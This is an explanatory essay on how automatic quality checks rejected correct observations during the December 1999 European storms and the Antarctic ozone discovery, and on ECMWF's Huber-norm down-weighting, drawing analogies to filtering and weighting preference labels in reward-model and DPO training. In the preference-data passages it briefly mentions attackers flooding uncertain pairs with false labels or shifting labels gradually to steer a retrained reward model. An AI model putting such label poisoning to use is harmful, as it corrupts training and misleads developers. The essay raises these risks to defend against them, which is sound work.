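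In an invented example, observation and forecast errors each have a standard deviation of 1 hPa, and the forecast errors at any two stations in the area have a correlation of 0.8. The flagging limit is then 2.8 hPa. The forecast has missed an arriving storm. Four stations have departures of −2.3, −2.4, −2.6 and −2.7 hPa, which fall within the limit and are not flagged. The check flags correct departures of −5.8 and −8.0 hPa at two stations closer to the storm, along with a departure of +10 hPa from a broken instrument.

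| Round | Unflagged neighbours | Factor s | Departures the check would accept | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.2 | −6.1 to +2.5 hPa | −5.8 hPa |
| 2 | 5 | 1.8 | −8.9 to +4.1 hPa | −8.0 hPa |
| 3 | 6 | 2.6 | −12.1 to +5.8 hPa | none |

With s fixed at 1, the first round would accept values from −5.4 to +1.8 hPa. Both storm readings would be rejected, and the process would stop there. The adaptive version accepts −5.8, which then helps support −8.0, and it still rejects the broken instrument.

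The wider tolerance can let smaller errors through. If the broken instrument had been only 5 hPa too high, the third round would have accepted it, even though every other station in the area was below the forecast. More ordinary neighbours would make this less likely, because one or two extreme readings would affect s less.

### Why only unflagged data may widen the tolerance

Suppose the check skipped the flagging step and counted every observation as a neighbour. Adding a reading 100 hPa too low to the four ordinary stations in the example would raise s to about 37 and the tolerance to about 130 hPa. That single gross error would let any plausible fault in the area pass the test.

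Flagging first prevents this. Every unflagged departure is within two expected standard deviations, and Dee and colleagues prove that s therefore has an upper bound at the start. In the example the bound is about 2.6, whatever the four readings are. After that, the tolerance can grow only as suspects pass the test, so an outlier without support from its neighbours never affects it. The first step still needs fixed statistics, but the outcome no longer depends on them alone.

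In areas with few neighbours, s would be little more than a guess, so a further parameter pulls it back towards 1 and the check relies on the fixed statistics again.

Dee and colleagues tried the method on an artificial line of 32 observation points. They gave the simulated departures twice the expected standard deviation and added a smooth bias, as might happen when a forecast is wrong across a region. None of the observations was faulty. With a fixed tolerance, the check readmitted three suspects in its first round and rejected all the others. The adaptive version accepted all 32.

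### NASA's analyses of Martin

The main test was the storm Martin. Dee and colleagues ran NASA's system, which produced an analysis every six hours on a one-degree grid, through the storm with a fixed tolerance and then with an adaptive one.

With the fixed tolerance, the analysis for noon on 27 December placed a weak low of 989.3 hPa over the Celtic Sea. The real low was further south-west, where the check had rejected a whole cluster of readings. The lowest three of those averaged 974.2 hPa. By 18:00 the storm was over France, and the analysed low was 978.8 hPa, while the three lowest readings averaged 968.8 hPa.

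The adaptive check accepted almost all the flagged observations, and the low at 18:00 deepened to 973.6 hPa, an improvement of 5.2 hPa, about half of the original error. Much of the improvement came from the previous cycle. Because the noon analysis had included the storm readings, the short forecast for 18:00 was about 4.5 hPa deeper before the new observations came in.

At noon the adaptive check rejected just one observation, a ship's report of 879.8 hPa. The report was obviously false, since it was almost 100 hPa below the other readings near the storm. A single wrong digit may have caused the error.

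The check's other rejections were less successful. A station on the French coast reported 971.3 hPa at 17:00, 976.8 hPa at 18:00 and 982.8 hPa at 19:00, as expected when a storm moves quickly inland. The check rejected the 17:00 report, although the report was probably correct. The forecast value was 983.6 hPa, and the surrounding observations did not support such a low pressure. The system treated all reports within a six-hour window as simultaneous, so the station's own two later readings counted as evidence against the first.

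The analysis for 06:00 that morning had excluded seven ship reports for similar reasons, and all seven were probably accurate. They came late in the time window and gave pressures about 10 hPa lower than reports from a few hours before. Nearby buoys had recorded the wind turning to the east, as it would around a developing low. But NASA's version compared pressure only with pressure and wind only with wind, so it could not use the buoys' wind reports to confirm the ships' pressure reports. Dee and colleagues think the model might have detected the storm earlier with the seven ship reports.

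The check reached the same final decision on every observation whether the flagging limit was two or three standard deviations. With a limit of two, it began with 57 suspects at 06:00, 153 at noon and 186 at 18:00. With a limit of three, it began with 10, 84 and 111.

In routine use, the check readmitted most of the readings it flagged. In January 2000 it flagged 9.4% of land-station pressure readings at first and rejected 1.2% in the end. Nobody knew how many of the flagged readings were really faulty, so the monthly figures can't show how often the check was right. The evidence that it made better decisions comes from individual cases such as the storm Martin, where people could later work out what the pressure must have been.

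### Lothar and the limits of better quality control

ECMWF later reran both storms with a much looser background check and a scheme based on the Huber norm, a function that reduces the weight of outliers instead of removing them. For Martin, according to Tavolato and Isaksen, every station kept at least 16% of its normal weight. The low moved west, closer to its observed position. Holm reports a new minimum of 968 hPa, compared with 970 hPa in ERA-Interim, and a maximum change of 5.6 hPa anywhere in the analysis. The main benefit was the better position, but the minimum was still 4.5 hPa above the lowest reading.

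Lothar improved much less. In ERA-Interim, the background check had again rejected the lowest pressure readings. ECMWF reran the case for 06:00 on 26 December, first at the same resolution and then at finer ones. Its system runs the forecast on one grid and uses observations to calculate corrections on a coarser one, so ECMWF can change the resolution of each grid separately.

| Run | Forecast grid (approx.) | Finest correction grid (approx.) | Lowest analysed pressure |
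|---|---|---|---|
| ERA-Interim | 80 km | 125 km | 978.0 hPa |
| New quality control | 80 km | 125 km | 976.9 hPa |
| New quality control | 60 km | 125 km | 976.4 hPa |
| New quality control | 60 km | 80 km | 975.6 hPa |
| New quality control | 40 km | 80 km | 974.3 hPa |

The lowest observed pressure was 962.4 hPa, so ERA-Interim's low was 15.6 hPa too shallow. Rejected observations explained only a small part of this error, since changing the quality control recovered 1.1 hPa. The finer grids recovered another 2.6 hPa, and the remaining 11.9 hPa was not recovered.

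Representativeness error accounts for some of the rest, since Lothar was small compared with the grid squares, but a coarse forecast grid can't be the whole explanation. In *Analysis and Forecast of Two Storms Characterized by Extreme Deepening Rates*, Reale and Riishojgaard (2003) used a later NASA system with grid squares about 100 km across. Its forecast from 66 hours ahead had a low of 961 hPa at 06:00 on 26 December, slightly out of place but as deep as the real storm. Its analysis for the same hour, which used the observations, had no closed low and was wrong by about 20 hPa. The model could therefore represent a storm like Lothar, but the assimilation failed to produce one in the analysis.

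Reale and Riishojgaard then tried eleven versions of the analysis. They added satellite winds, raised or lowered the weight of observations, and cut the distance over which each observation could influence its surroundings from 6,000 km to 3,000 km. The versions that improved the analysis lowered Lothar's central pressure at 06:00 by only about 0.5 to 2 hPa. The changes had a larger effect on Martin.

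Accepting more observations achieves so little partly because σb, the forecast's expected error, also sets the weight of each accepted observation. If the expected errors of the observation and the forecast are both 1 hPa, a reading 15 hPa below the forecast puts the analysis 7.5 hPa below the forecast. If the forecast's real error that day is 5 hPa, the same reading should put the analysis 14.4 hPa below. Dee and colleagues' method rescales the tolerance for rejection, but the global analysis afterwards still uses the original statistics.

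The quality of the forecast model matters too. Météo-France had changed its model's physics two months before the storms, after failing to forecast a storm in December 1998. When Geleyn and colleagues reran the Lothar forecast with the old physics, it was much worse. The most important change was to the exchange of heat and moisture in stable air near the ground, and most of the benefit came through the short forecasts within the assimilation cycle. A better background would have made the correct readings less surprising.

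Missing data can also mislead researchers who use the analyses later. Ulbrich and colleagues used ECMWF's analyses and describe Lothar as a shallow disturbance over the Atlantic, held down by an unexplained "lid" until it reached Europe. Reale and Riishojgaard suggest that the storm may have looked shallow only because observations higher up were missing or the system had rejected them.

### When there are too few neighbours

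The adaptive check can restore a correct observation that was flagged as an outlier only if some unflagged neighbours support it. If the first step flags every observation in an area, the algorithm has none left to predict from and rejects them all. Dee and colleagues say that this can happen when a few isolated stations observe an extreme event. France had a dense network of good stations, so readings of Martin could support one another once the storm was ashore. The first two or three ships to meet a storm over open ocean may have no such support. The adaptive check is then no better than the fixed one, although each report is most valuable in that situation.

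Something similar can happen with preference data. A reward model trained mostly on general conversation may be overconfident on an unfamiliar kind of task, and a developer may delete every label that contradicts it. The remaining labels all agree with the reward model, so a new reward model trained on them will be more confident in the same mistakes. The error reinforces itself more than in weather forecasting, where the accepted readings still pull the analysis slightly towards the storm.

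Dee and colleagues' remedy is hard to apply to preference labels, because a label records which response the rater preferred but not by how much. In the pressure example, the four unflagged stations all reported pressures about 2.5 hPa below the forecast, which strongly suggested that the forecast was too high. On pairs where the reward model is confident, every unflagged label agrees with it, so the unflagged labels give no sign that the model is wrong.

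A developer could instead look at similar pairs for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain. If the model gives one response a 60% chance of being preferred, a label favoring the other is unremarkable and gets no flag. But if 60% of annotators choose the other response when the model predicts 40%, the model's predictions are probably wrong for this type of task, and the developer has reason to be more lenient with contrary labels on the confident pairs too. This would require enough pairs of the same type and a way to decide which pairs are similar. An attacker could also flood the uncertain pairs with false labels to widen the tolerance for labels on other pairs, a risk that doesn't arise with broken barometers because they don't coordinate their errors.

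No statistical rule of this kind will help much with a rare topic that has only a handful of labels. But the developer can ask several more annotators to judge the same pair, an option the forecasters didn't have with the ships' reports from the morning of 27 December.

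## Low ozone readings over Antarctica flagged as errors

In the storms of December 1999, automatic checks rejected correct readings for a day or two. The best-known story about rejected measurements concerns the ozone layer over Antarctica, which began to thin sharply each spring in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and air conditioners, were the main cause of the loss, which soon became known as the ozone hole.

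NASA's software flagged a satellite's low ozone readings over Antarctica as errors but kept them, and the team processing the data noticed them in the summer of 1984, almost a year before British scientists announced the ozone hole in a 1985 paper. In the popular story, the software deleted the readings and NASA found them only after the British announcement. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, tried to trace a version that blamed robust statistical methods. Colleagues had heard the story, but none could supply any facts. Richard McPeters, who headed the NASA team, then replied with a detailed letter. The software used a fixed lower limit, a much simpler method than robust statistics.

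### How the limit worked

The Nimbus 7 satellite, launched in October 1978, carried the TOMS instrument, which mapped the total ozone between the ground and space. A companion instrument, SBUV, also estimated how much ozone lay at each height. Both measured sunlight scattered back by the atmosphere. Scientists express total ozone in Dobson units (DU), and 100 DU would make a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure.

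Calculating ozone from scattered light is an unstable problem, so the software needed prior information about the likely answer. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) explains that the software used 21 standard profiles of typical ozone amounts at different heights. Their totals ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units (DU), and the software could not reliably process readings far outside that range.

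The quality check on TOMS satellite data flagged any ozone reading below 180 Dobson units (DU) as a possible error. In a letter, McPeters defended this limit as reasonable because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. TOMS made about 50 million measurements a year, and encoding or transmission errors were bound to spoil a few of them.

The team could not get correct values just by removing the flag, because the standard profiles were part of the calculation. They first had to extend the profiles to lower totals, which they did by continuing the straight-line trend between the profiles for 250 and 200 DU. At each height, the ozone in a 150 DU profile would be

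P(150) = P(200) − [P(250) − P(200)].

The new profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, but Bhartia and McPeters report that this did not cause large errors in total ozone. Estimates of ozone at each height were affected more. McPeters, Hudson and colleagues (1986), in *The vertical ozone distribution in the Antarctic ozone minimum measured by SBUV*, found that the archived profiles were wrong because the software had started from an unsuitable first guess. A better first guess brought the profiles much closer to balloon measurements from Syowa, a Japanese station in Antarctica.

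### What the team did with the flagged readings

Processing ran about nine months behind, so the team did not see the readings from October 1983 until June or July 1984. McPeters recalls a sudden increase in flags for low ozone. The satellite was well past its one-year design life, so a fault was a natural explanation. According to NASA's account, the sun is also very low over Antarctica in spring, and nobody was sure how that affected the readings.

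The team looked for ground measurements, but the only suitable ones they had came from the South Pole, where the station reported about 300 DU while the satellite showed less than 180. The station's readings were wrong because its staff had used the wrong wavelengths, and the station later withdrew them. But at the time it was a trusted source and its values looked normal. Its readings from October 1984 agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary of the findings to a conference in Prague.

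The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone from the ground at Halley, its station on the Antarctic coast. In *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) reported that spring ozone had fallen considerably and suggested chlorine as the cause.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1983 | Jonathan Shanklin writes to NASA's Wallops site about values near 200 DU at Halley and asks whether satellites confirm them |
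| November 1983 | Wallops replies that it has passed the letter on internally. No record shows that it reached the satellite team at another site |
| June or July 1984 | The satellite team notices the flags in the data from October 1983 |
| December 1984 | The team submits its conference summary, and the British group finishes its paper around Christmas |
| May 1985 | *Nature* publishes the British paper |
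| August 1985 | The satellite team shows its map of the hole in Prague |
| November 1985 | The *New York Times* prints a satellite map |
| August 1986 | *Nature* publishes NASA's first full paper on the satellite trend |

Most of this chronology comes from NASA scientists defending their own work, but the conference summary supports their account. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, provides a copy of the summary and blames the delay mainly on poor communication between research groups. McPeters says the story of the deleted data began when a colleague who had not been directly involved in the processing gave a wrong answer in a television interview.

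Joseph Farman, lead author of the British paper, agreed that NASA had not deleted the readings. In an interview quoted by a reader below Schmidt's article, he also said that NASA knew about the low values by about January 1985. He complained that the software had flagged about 70% of one October's data and nobody was looking. Shanklin likewise writes, in the National Library of Scotland's *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole*, that the satellite scientists missed the hole partly because they hadn't looked at what their quality control was rejecting. Bhartia and McPeters say the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. The conference summary shows that the team had investigated by December 1984, but not how quickly they began.

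They may also have had an earlier chance. NASA's *Annual Records*, which gives the modern satellite figures, lists a low of 170 DU for 1982, already below the limit. McPeters names 1983 as the first year that readings in the hole fell below it. Later corrections to the data may explain the difference. In Hansen (2012), *Discovering the ozone hole*, Pawan Bhartia recalls hints in 1981 but no clear sign until about 1983.

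### What the ground instruments added

The satellite team lacked a long record from another kind of instrument. The Halley station had one, made with a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares sunlight at wavelengths that ozone absorbs strongly and weakly. But Halley did not send its data to the international archive that the team consulted.

The British group had to rule out faults in its own measurements. Shanklin describes the checks in an interview (Norton 1999, *Jon Shanklin*). In the summer of 1981–82, he ran a new instrument beside the old one at Halley for two weeks, and their results agreed. Monthly tests with standard lamps showed no seasonal fault. The observers changed every two years, but the low values continued. Ozone had fallen in October but not in March, a pattern that most instrument faults would be unlikely to produce.

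People can also dismiss surprising data on their own. Shanklin recalls pointing out the low October values to Farman, who at first gave them little weight because October ozone varied with the timing of the spring warming. The group expected any real decline to show first in late summer and autumn, when ozone was steadier. Shanklin then worked through about ten years of backlogged records and plotted the values together, which showed a systematic decline.

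The prevailing theory also gave scientists little reason to look for ozone loss over Antarctica. Bhartia and McPeters say scientists expected CFCs to reduce total ozone by only about 1% a decade, with the clearest losses at a height of about 40 km. Farman and colleagues criticise the common practice of using model results for 30° north as estimates for the whole world.

Spring ozone readings at Halley had also been unexpectedly low almost thirty years earlier. The British Antarctic Survey quotes Gordon Dobson, who designed the spectrophotometer, as saying that the station's first spring readings, in 1956, were about 150 units lower than his group expected from measurements at Spitsbergen in the Arctic, shifted by six months. The group suspected the observer or the instrument until the same pattern returned the following year. These low values were natural, because winds around the pole kept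 ozone-rich air out until late spring. The later hole was a further loss of ozone.

### A background that went out of date

A weather forecast's background changes every few hours, but the limit for flagging low ozone readings stayed at 180 DU whatever the satellite measured. In *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, Solomon, Garcia and colleagues describe a smooth decline at Halley that occurred only in spring and began about 1975. The satellite record begins a few years later.

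| Year | Lowest reading | Largest area of the hole | Below the 180 DU limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 194 DU | 1.1 million km² | No |
| 1980 | 192 DU | 3.3 million km² | No |
| 1981 | 195 DU | 3.1 million km² | No |
| 1982 | 170 DU | 10.8 million km² | Yes |
| 1983 | 154 DU | 12.2 million km² | Yes |
| 1984 | 144 DU | 14.7 million km² | Yes |
| 1985 | 124 DU | 18.8 million km² | Yes |

The limit could not reveal a gradual decline because it was applied to each reading separately. No readings were flagged until they fell below 180 DU, and then each was flagged as a possible error. The trend was surprising, but Bhartia and McPeters point out that individual readings near 200 DU were not, since satellites had recorded such values over Antarctica since 1970.

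One alternative is to compare each year's lowest reading with the average of the previous three. From 1982 to 1985, the readings would have been 24 to 32 DU below that moving average, so a tolerance of 40 DU would have accepted them all. But the moving average falls with the readings, so it hides the size of the decline. By 1985 the lowest reading was 70 DU below the average for 1979–81. A centre could use the moving average to decide which readings to accept and keep the 1979–81 average to measure long-term change.

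A frozen reward model used to filter preference labels is also a fixed background. If users begin to want shorter answers, more and more correct labels will contradict the model. Retraining it every month on the accepted labels would let it follow gradual changes, but an attacker could then steer it by shifting the labels a little at a time.

### Deleting, flagging and keeping

If NASA had deleted the low readings from October 1983, nobody could have taken them again. Because they were only flagged, the team could recalculate them with better profiles. Checking them took several months, mostly because the South Pole data were wrong. Schmidt thinks that even without the British paper, NASA or another group would soon have reported the hole, with similar effects on the treaty that phased out CFCs.

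Keeping every reading without a flag would have avoided rejecting the low ones, but the maps would then have included faulty readings. If one reading in a thousand was faulty, that would be about 50,000 false values a year. Users would also have had no warning that the software had calculated the readings inside the ozone hole from unsuitable profiles.

A label that the developer flags and leaves out of training affects a language model no more than a deleted one. Flagging is better than deleting only if somebody reviews the label and puts it back for a later training run. Farman complained that NASA would spend millions of dollars on launching an instrument but would not pay one salary for somebody to look at the results.

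Having people review the failures may not be enough to explain them. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls being asked in 1978 to map where the software had failed on data from an older satellite, Nimbus 4. Failures caused by ozone values below a limit that Kleespies remembers as 200 DU clustered over Antarctica. Senior scientists discussed the map for most of an hour and reached no conclusion. Kleespies now regards it as an early sign of ozone destruction, but the data were from 1970–71, several years before the decline at Halley began. The cluster may have reflected naturally low spring values or errors in the calculation. In either case, it showed that the software worked badly in that region.

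### Counting rejections by place and date

The flags of October 1983 formed a block over Antarctica, while readings from the rest of the world looked normal. Random transmission errors were an unlikely explanation, because they would have scattered flags across the map. But the instrument might still have had trouble with low sunlight. A buddy check could not have ruled this out, since the neighbouring readings all came from the same instrument and would have shared its faults.

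Dee and colleagues recommended monitoring the overall share of flagged observations, and the ozone case shows why a developer should also break the count down, for example by topic. Suppose a filter usually rejects 2% of preference labels. In a weekly batch of 50,000 labels, it should reject about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 31. If one topic has 500 labels, it should reject about 10 of those, with a standard deviation of about 3.

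Suppose that it rejects 40 labels on that topic. The batch total rises by 30, less than one standard deviation, so nobody watching only the total would notice. But the topic's count is more than nine standard deviations too high, and a rule that called for a review at 20 rejections would easily catch it. With 100 topics of this size, chance alone would trigger a review about once every three weeks, which seems acceptable.

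The developer needs to keep each rejected label with its topic, date, annotator and filter version, because these details help to separate the possible causes. If a judge model's training ended before an election, it may reject correct answers that name the winner. Those rejections will start on a particular date and come from many annotators. A cluster of rejections from one annotator could be due to a misunderstanding, and one from a group of new accounts could be an attack, so the developer should review a cluster before readmitting it.

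For the review, the developer could ask new annotators to judge a sample without seeing the original labels or the filter's results. The annotators should come from more than one source, since the satellite team lost several months by relying on a single station whose readings were wrong.

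## The European weather centre's move from rejecting to down-weighting, 2009

Until 8 September 2009, ECMWF's system ignored almost any reading that differed too much from the forecast. Since then, such a reading from a land station, ship, aircraft or weather balloon can still have a limited influence on the analysis. The change improved the analysis of several extreme events, but in testing it also let one faulty station in Antarctica shift the analysis about 9 hPa away from the true value.

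Developers make a similar choice when they pick a loss function for preference labels, because the loss determines how much a surprising label can change the model.

### Eighteen months of departures

ECMWF's old method used the "Gaussian plus flat" model, which assumes that outliers have nothing to do with the weather. If that were true, the count of departures would level off in the tail, and a departure of eight standard deviations would be about as common as one of six. Tavolato and Isaksen checked this against 18 months of departures from 2006 and 2007. They plotted the counts for each type of instrument on a logarithmic scale, where a Gaussian distribution appears as a parabola, an exponential one as a sloping straight line and a flat one as a horizontal line.

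Most of the tails sloped downwards in straight lines from about two to nine standard deviations. Large departures were much more common than in a Gaussian distribution, but they still became rarer as their size increased. Most outliers therefore still carried some information about the weather.

*On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control* describes a few exceptions. From March to May 2007, Chinese aircraft reported temperatures above 0 °C with the wrong sign, which produced an almost flat tail. Pressure readings from the northern hemisphere had a bump between five and ten standard deviations. Many of the readings in the bump came from stations in Alpine valleys. The model's mountains are too smooth to include these valleys, so this was a representativeness error.

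Automation may explain why flat tails were so rare. Automatic stations don't swap two digits or confuse east with west, as human observers sometimes did. When an automatic station breaks, it tends to get every report wrong, so the fault soon shows in its record. ECMWF puts such stations on a blacklist ("blocklist" in its current documentation), which excludes them whatever their latest reading. Pressure reports from tropical airports had odd bumps on both sides of the distribution, but once Tavolato and Isaksen removed the blacklisted stations, the remaining reports also had exponential tails.

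The paper acknowledges a weakness in this evidence. A departure combines observation error with forecast error, and the analysis of the tails assumes that forecast errors are Gaussian. If some large departures came from unusually bad forecasts, the readings behind them were correct, and even a reduced weight was too low.

### The Huber norm

The penalty for a departure is minus the logarithm of its probability, and the slope of the penalty is how strongly the observation pulls the analysis towards it. With a Gaussian distribution, the pull grows in proportion to the departure. In a flat tail, the pull is zero, because moving the analysis closer to the observation does not make the observation more probable. In an exponential tail, the pull is constant.

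The Huber norm, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, joins a Gaussian centre to exponential tails. If d is the departure in standard deviations of the observation error, and c is the transition point between the two parts, the cost is

J(d) = d²/2 when |d| ≤ c, and c|d| − c²/2 when |d| > c.

ECMWF defines an observation's weight as this cost divided by the Gaussian cost, d²/2. Beyond the transition point, the weight is

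W = (2c|d| − c²) / d².

With c = 1.5 and a departure of six standard deviations, W is (18 − 2.25) / 36, or about 0.44. The ratio of the slopes, c/|d|, is lower, at 0.25. The next table gives the pull itself. The "Gaussian plus flat" values use the settings from the earlier pressure example, a 2% prior and a k of 0.02 per hPa, with an observation error of 1 hPa.

| Departure | Pull, Gaussian | Pull, Huber (c = 1.5) | Pull, Gaussian plus flat |
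|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 0.0001 |

The Huber norm is stricter than the old method at three standard deviations and much more generous at six.

The Huber norm also lets outliers support one another. Suppose that the forecast and each station have expected errors of 1 hPa, and one station reports a pressure 6 hPa below the forecast. The Gaussian model lowers the analysis by 3 hPa and the Huber norm lowers it by 1.5 hPa. If three stations report the same value, both lower it by 4.5 hPa. "Gaussian plus flat" hardly changes the analysis in either case. With three stations, a better solution exists near 4.5 hPa below the forecast, but a search that starts from the forecast won't find it, because readings 6 hPa away get almost no weight.

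The best transition point varied from about 0.1 to more than 2 between types of observation, so ECMWF fitted each type separately. It also reduced the expected observation errors by about 20% on average, since they now applied only to the good readings in the centre of the distribution. A 20% reduction gives an ordinary reading about 1.6 times as much weight.

Because down-weighting limited each reading's influence, ECMWF could relax the background check from about 5 standard deviations to about 15. The check then served mainly to catch absurd values, such as a temperature of zero kelvin.

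### Rejections and forecasts after the change

*On the use of a Huber norm* compares the old and new systems on the same observations from 15 November to 31 December 2008.

| Observation | Rejected by background check, old | Rejected, new | Weight below 25%, old | Weight below 25%, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, land stations | 0.58% | 0.19% | 0.11% | 0.42% |
| Pressure, ships | 0.94% | 0.17% | 0.97% | 2.56% |
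| Wind, ships | 0.77% | 0.02% | 0.43% | 5.44% |
| Wind, drifting buoys | 4.05% | 0.77% | 1.56% | 6.63% |
| Temperature, balloons (100–900 hPa) | 0.54% | 0.02% | 0.66% | 0.70% |

Of the 5.4 million pressure reports from land over six and a half weeks, the new check rejected about 21,000 fewer than the old one. But the new system gave little or no weight to more observations overall. For ship winds, the share rejected or given a weight below 25% rose from 1.2% to 5.5%. Nearly all of these kept some influence, whereas the old method would have given them almost none.

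The most striking improvement was in a forecast from June 2008. Several centres' five-day forecasts for Europe were so poor that their scores fell below zero, meaning the predicted pattern was closer to the opposite of what happened. ECMWF traced its own failure to its system's rejection of balloon and aircraft readings from about 12 km above North America, most of them by a small margin. When researchers reran the case with the new method, it used all of these readings and the forecast was much better.

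The new method also produced deeper tropical cyclones in the analysis. The analysed central pressures of Hurricanes Ike (2008) and Bill (2009) came closer to the measured values, helped by dropsondes, instruments that aircraft release into a storm. Typhoon Hagupit (2008) was also deeper in the analysis, but there are no pressure measurements from its centre to check this against. The reruns of the December 1999 storms gave mixed results, as described earlier.

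Researchers chose these cases because they expected the method to help. Over three ordinary months in 2008, forecasts improved slightly in Europe and the rest of the northern hemisphere but not in the southern hemisphere. The researchers also changed the check, the cost function and the observation errors together, so the tests don't show how much each contributed.

ECMWF has kept the method. In the lecture *20 Years of Variational Data Assimilation*, Fisher (2015) listed it among the good ideas that had worked in practice. According to ECMWF's documentation for the system in use since May 2026, the Huber norm still applies to conventional (non-satellite) observations. For land stations, the background check flags departures beyond 3 standard deviations and rejects only those beyond 18. A reading with a weight below 25% is flagged "rejected" but still has a small effect on the analysis.

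### The biased station in Antarctica

One Antarctic station sent hourly pressure reports that were about 18 hPa too low, probably because ECMWF had the wrong altitude for it. In a test covering December 1999, even the relaxed check rejected almost all of the station's reports for the first week or so. On 26 December the departures from the background shrank slightly and some reports passed.

Each report had only a small weight, but they all shifted the analysis in the same direction, and no nearby station offset them. The analysis moved slightly towards the station's reports, and the next forecast started from that analysis, so the station's next reports differed less from the forecast. Within about five cycles the forecast had moved 8 hPa. A separate scheme for correcting biased stations, which worked only on departures up to 15 hPa, then took effect and treated the remaining 9 hPa as station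 bias. This removed the disagreement but left the analysis about 9 hPa too low.

A simplified calculation shows why the limit on each reading's pull didn't help. Suppose the forecast and the station have expected errors of 1 hPa, c is 1.5, and the station's readings are 18 hPa too low. One reading lowers the analysis by 1.5 hPa. Six readings, one per hour, lower it by 9 hPa. If the next forecast keeps the whole error, six more readings lower the analysis by another 7.7 hPa, leaving it only 1.3 hPa from the station's readings, which now look ordinary.

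The mistake is to count six readings with the same fault as six independent pieces of evidence. If n readings have errors with standard deviation σo and correlation r between every pair, the error variance of their average is

σo² [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

Averaging six readings reduces the variance to one sixth of a single reading's when r = 0, but it gives no improvement when the readings share a constant bias, because r is then effectively 1.

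ECMWF had met this problem before. Järvinen, Andersson and Bouttier (1999), in *Variational assimilation of time sequences of surface observations with serially correlated errors*, describe tests of using hourly reports. Forecasts for the northern hemisphere stayed the same or improved slightly, but those for the southern hemisphere became clearly worse. A few isolated, biased stations at the edge of the Antarctic plateau caused the decline. In one case, the error they introduced drifted into a region of active weather within two days and grew there.

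The remedy was to assume that a station's errors at different hours were correlated, which raised the expected error of a six-hour average by half, and to make a single decision to keep or reject each station's whole sequence of reports. Either change alone helped only a little, but together they removed much of the error because the single decision now rejected more of the biased sequences.

In 2005 ECMWF began to estimate and subtract each station's bias, and stopped assuming correlated errors. Bias correction seems the better solution for a station with the wrong altitude, because its barometer still measures pressure changes well. But when researchers relaxed the background check, they forgot to raise the correction scheme's 15 hPa limit to match. With the limit at 25 hPa, the scheme subtracted 17 hPa from the Antarctic station's readings and the false low disappeared.

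### The same choice in preference training

For a preference label, let z be the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, or the equivalent quantity in DPO. It is negative when the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order from the label. The usual loss is −log σ(z), where σ is the logistic function. The size of its gradient with respect to z is 1 − σ(z), which never exceeds 1.

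When z is very negative, the loss is almost equal to −z, so it has a linear tail. Ordinary preference training, including DPO, therefore already treats contradicted labels much as the Huber norm treats outliers. One difference is that a label the model confidently agrees with has almost no influence on training.

Now suppose that each label has a probability ε of being recorded the wrong way round. The probability of the recorded label is (1 − ε)σ(z) + ε[1 − σ(z)], which gives the loss

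−log[ ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z) ].

This loss can never exceed −log ε, so it flattens out for strongly contradicted labels. Its pull, divided by the pull of the ordinary loss, is

1 − ε / [ ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z) ].

If the share of random clicks is 2ε, half of which are right by chance, the fraction being subtracted is the probability that the label is a random click. In the earlier example, 5% of labels were random clicks and the model's probability for the labelled winner was 2%, so the label had a 0.57 probability of being a random click and would keep 43% of its ordinary pull. "Gaussian plus flat" likewise multiplies each observation's pull by the probability that the observation is good.

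Two better-known losses also use ε. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, trains on a mixture of the label and its opposite:

(1 − ε)[−log σ(z)] + ε[−log σ(−z)].

Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts the opposite label instead:

{ (1 − ε)[−log σ(z)] − ε[−log σ(−z)] } / (1 − 2ε).

If flips are random, this loss equals, on average, the ordinary loss on correct labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests an ε from 0.05 to 0.2 for most real annotation. The table below uses 0.1.

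| z | Model's chance for labelled winner | Pull, ordinary loss | Pull, cDPO | Pull, rDPO | Pull, flip likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.43 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| −6 | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.02 |

Only the flip likelihood, the loss derived above, comes close to ignoring strongly contradicted labels. cDPO falls between it and the ordinary loss, but much closer to the latter. It mainly stops the model from becoming more than 90% confident, which is why the pull turns negative in the first row. rDPO gives a contradicted label more pull than ordinary training does. It corrects the average effect of flips across the dataset without trying to find the flipped labels.

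The losses also treat honest disagreement differently. If the earlier 70–30 split between brief and thorough answers contains no mistakes, the ordinary loss leads the model to predict 70%, given enough labels. With ε = 0.1, cDPO leads it to 66%, while rDPO and the flip likelihood lead it to 75%. With ε = 0.3, the last two would lead it towards 100%, because they would treat all the minority labels as mistakes.

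### How the losses compare in tests

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared these losses in simulations with known true preferences. When the flipped labels were all on clear-cut pairs, and so resembled gross errors, the flip likelihood reduced the error in the estimated direction of preference from 0.150 to 0.093. Perfect labels would have given 0.078. rDPO reduced the error only to 0.147, as one would expect from a loss that lets contradicted labels keep their full influence.

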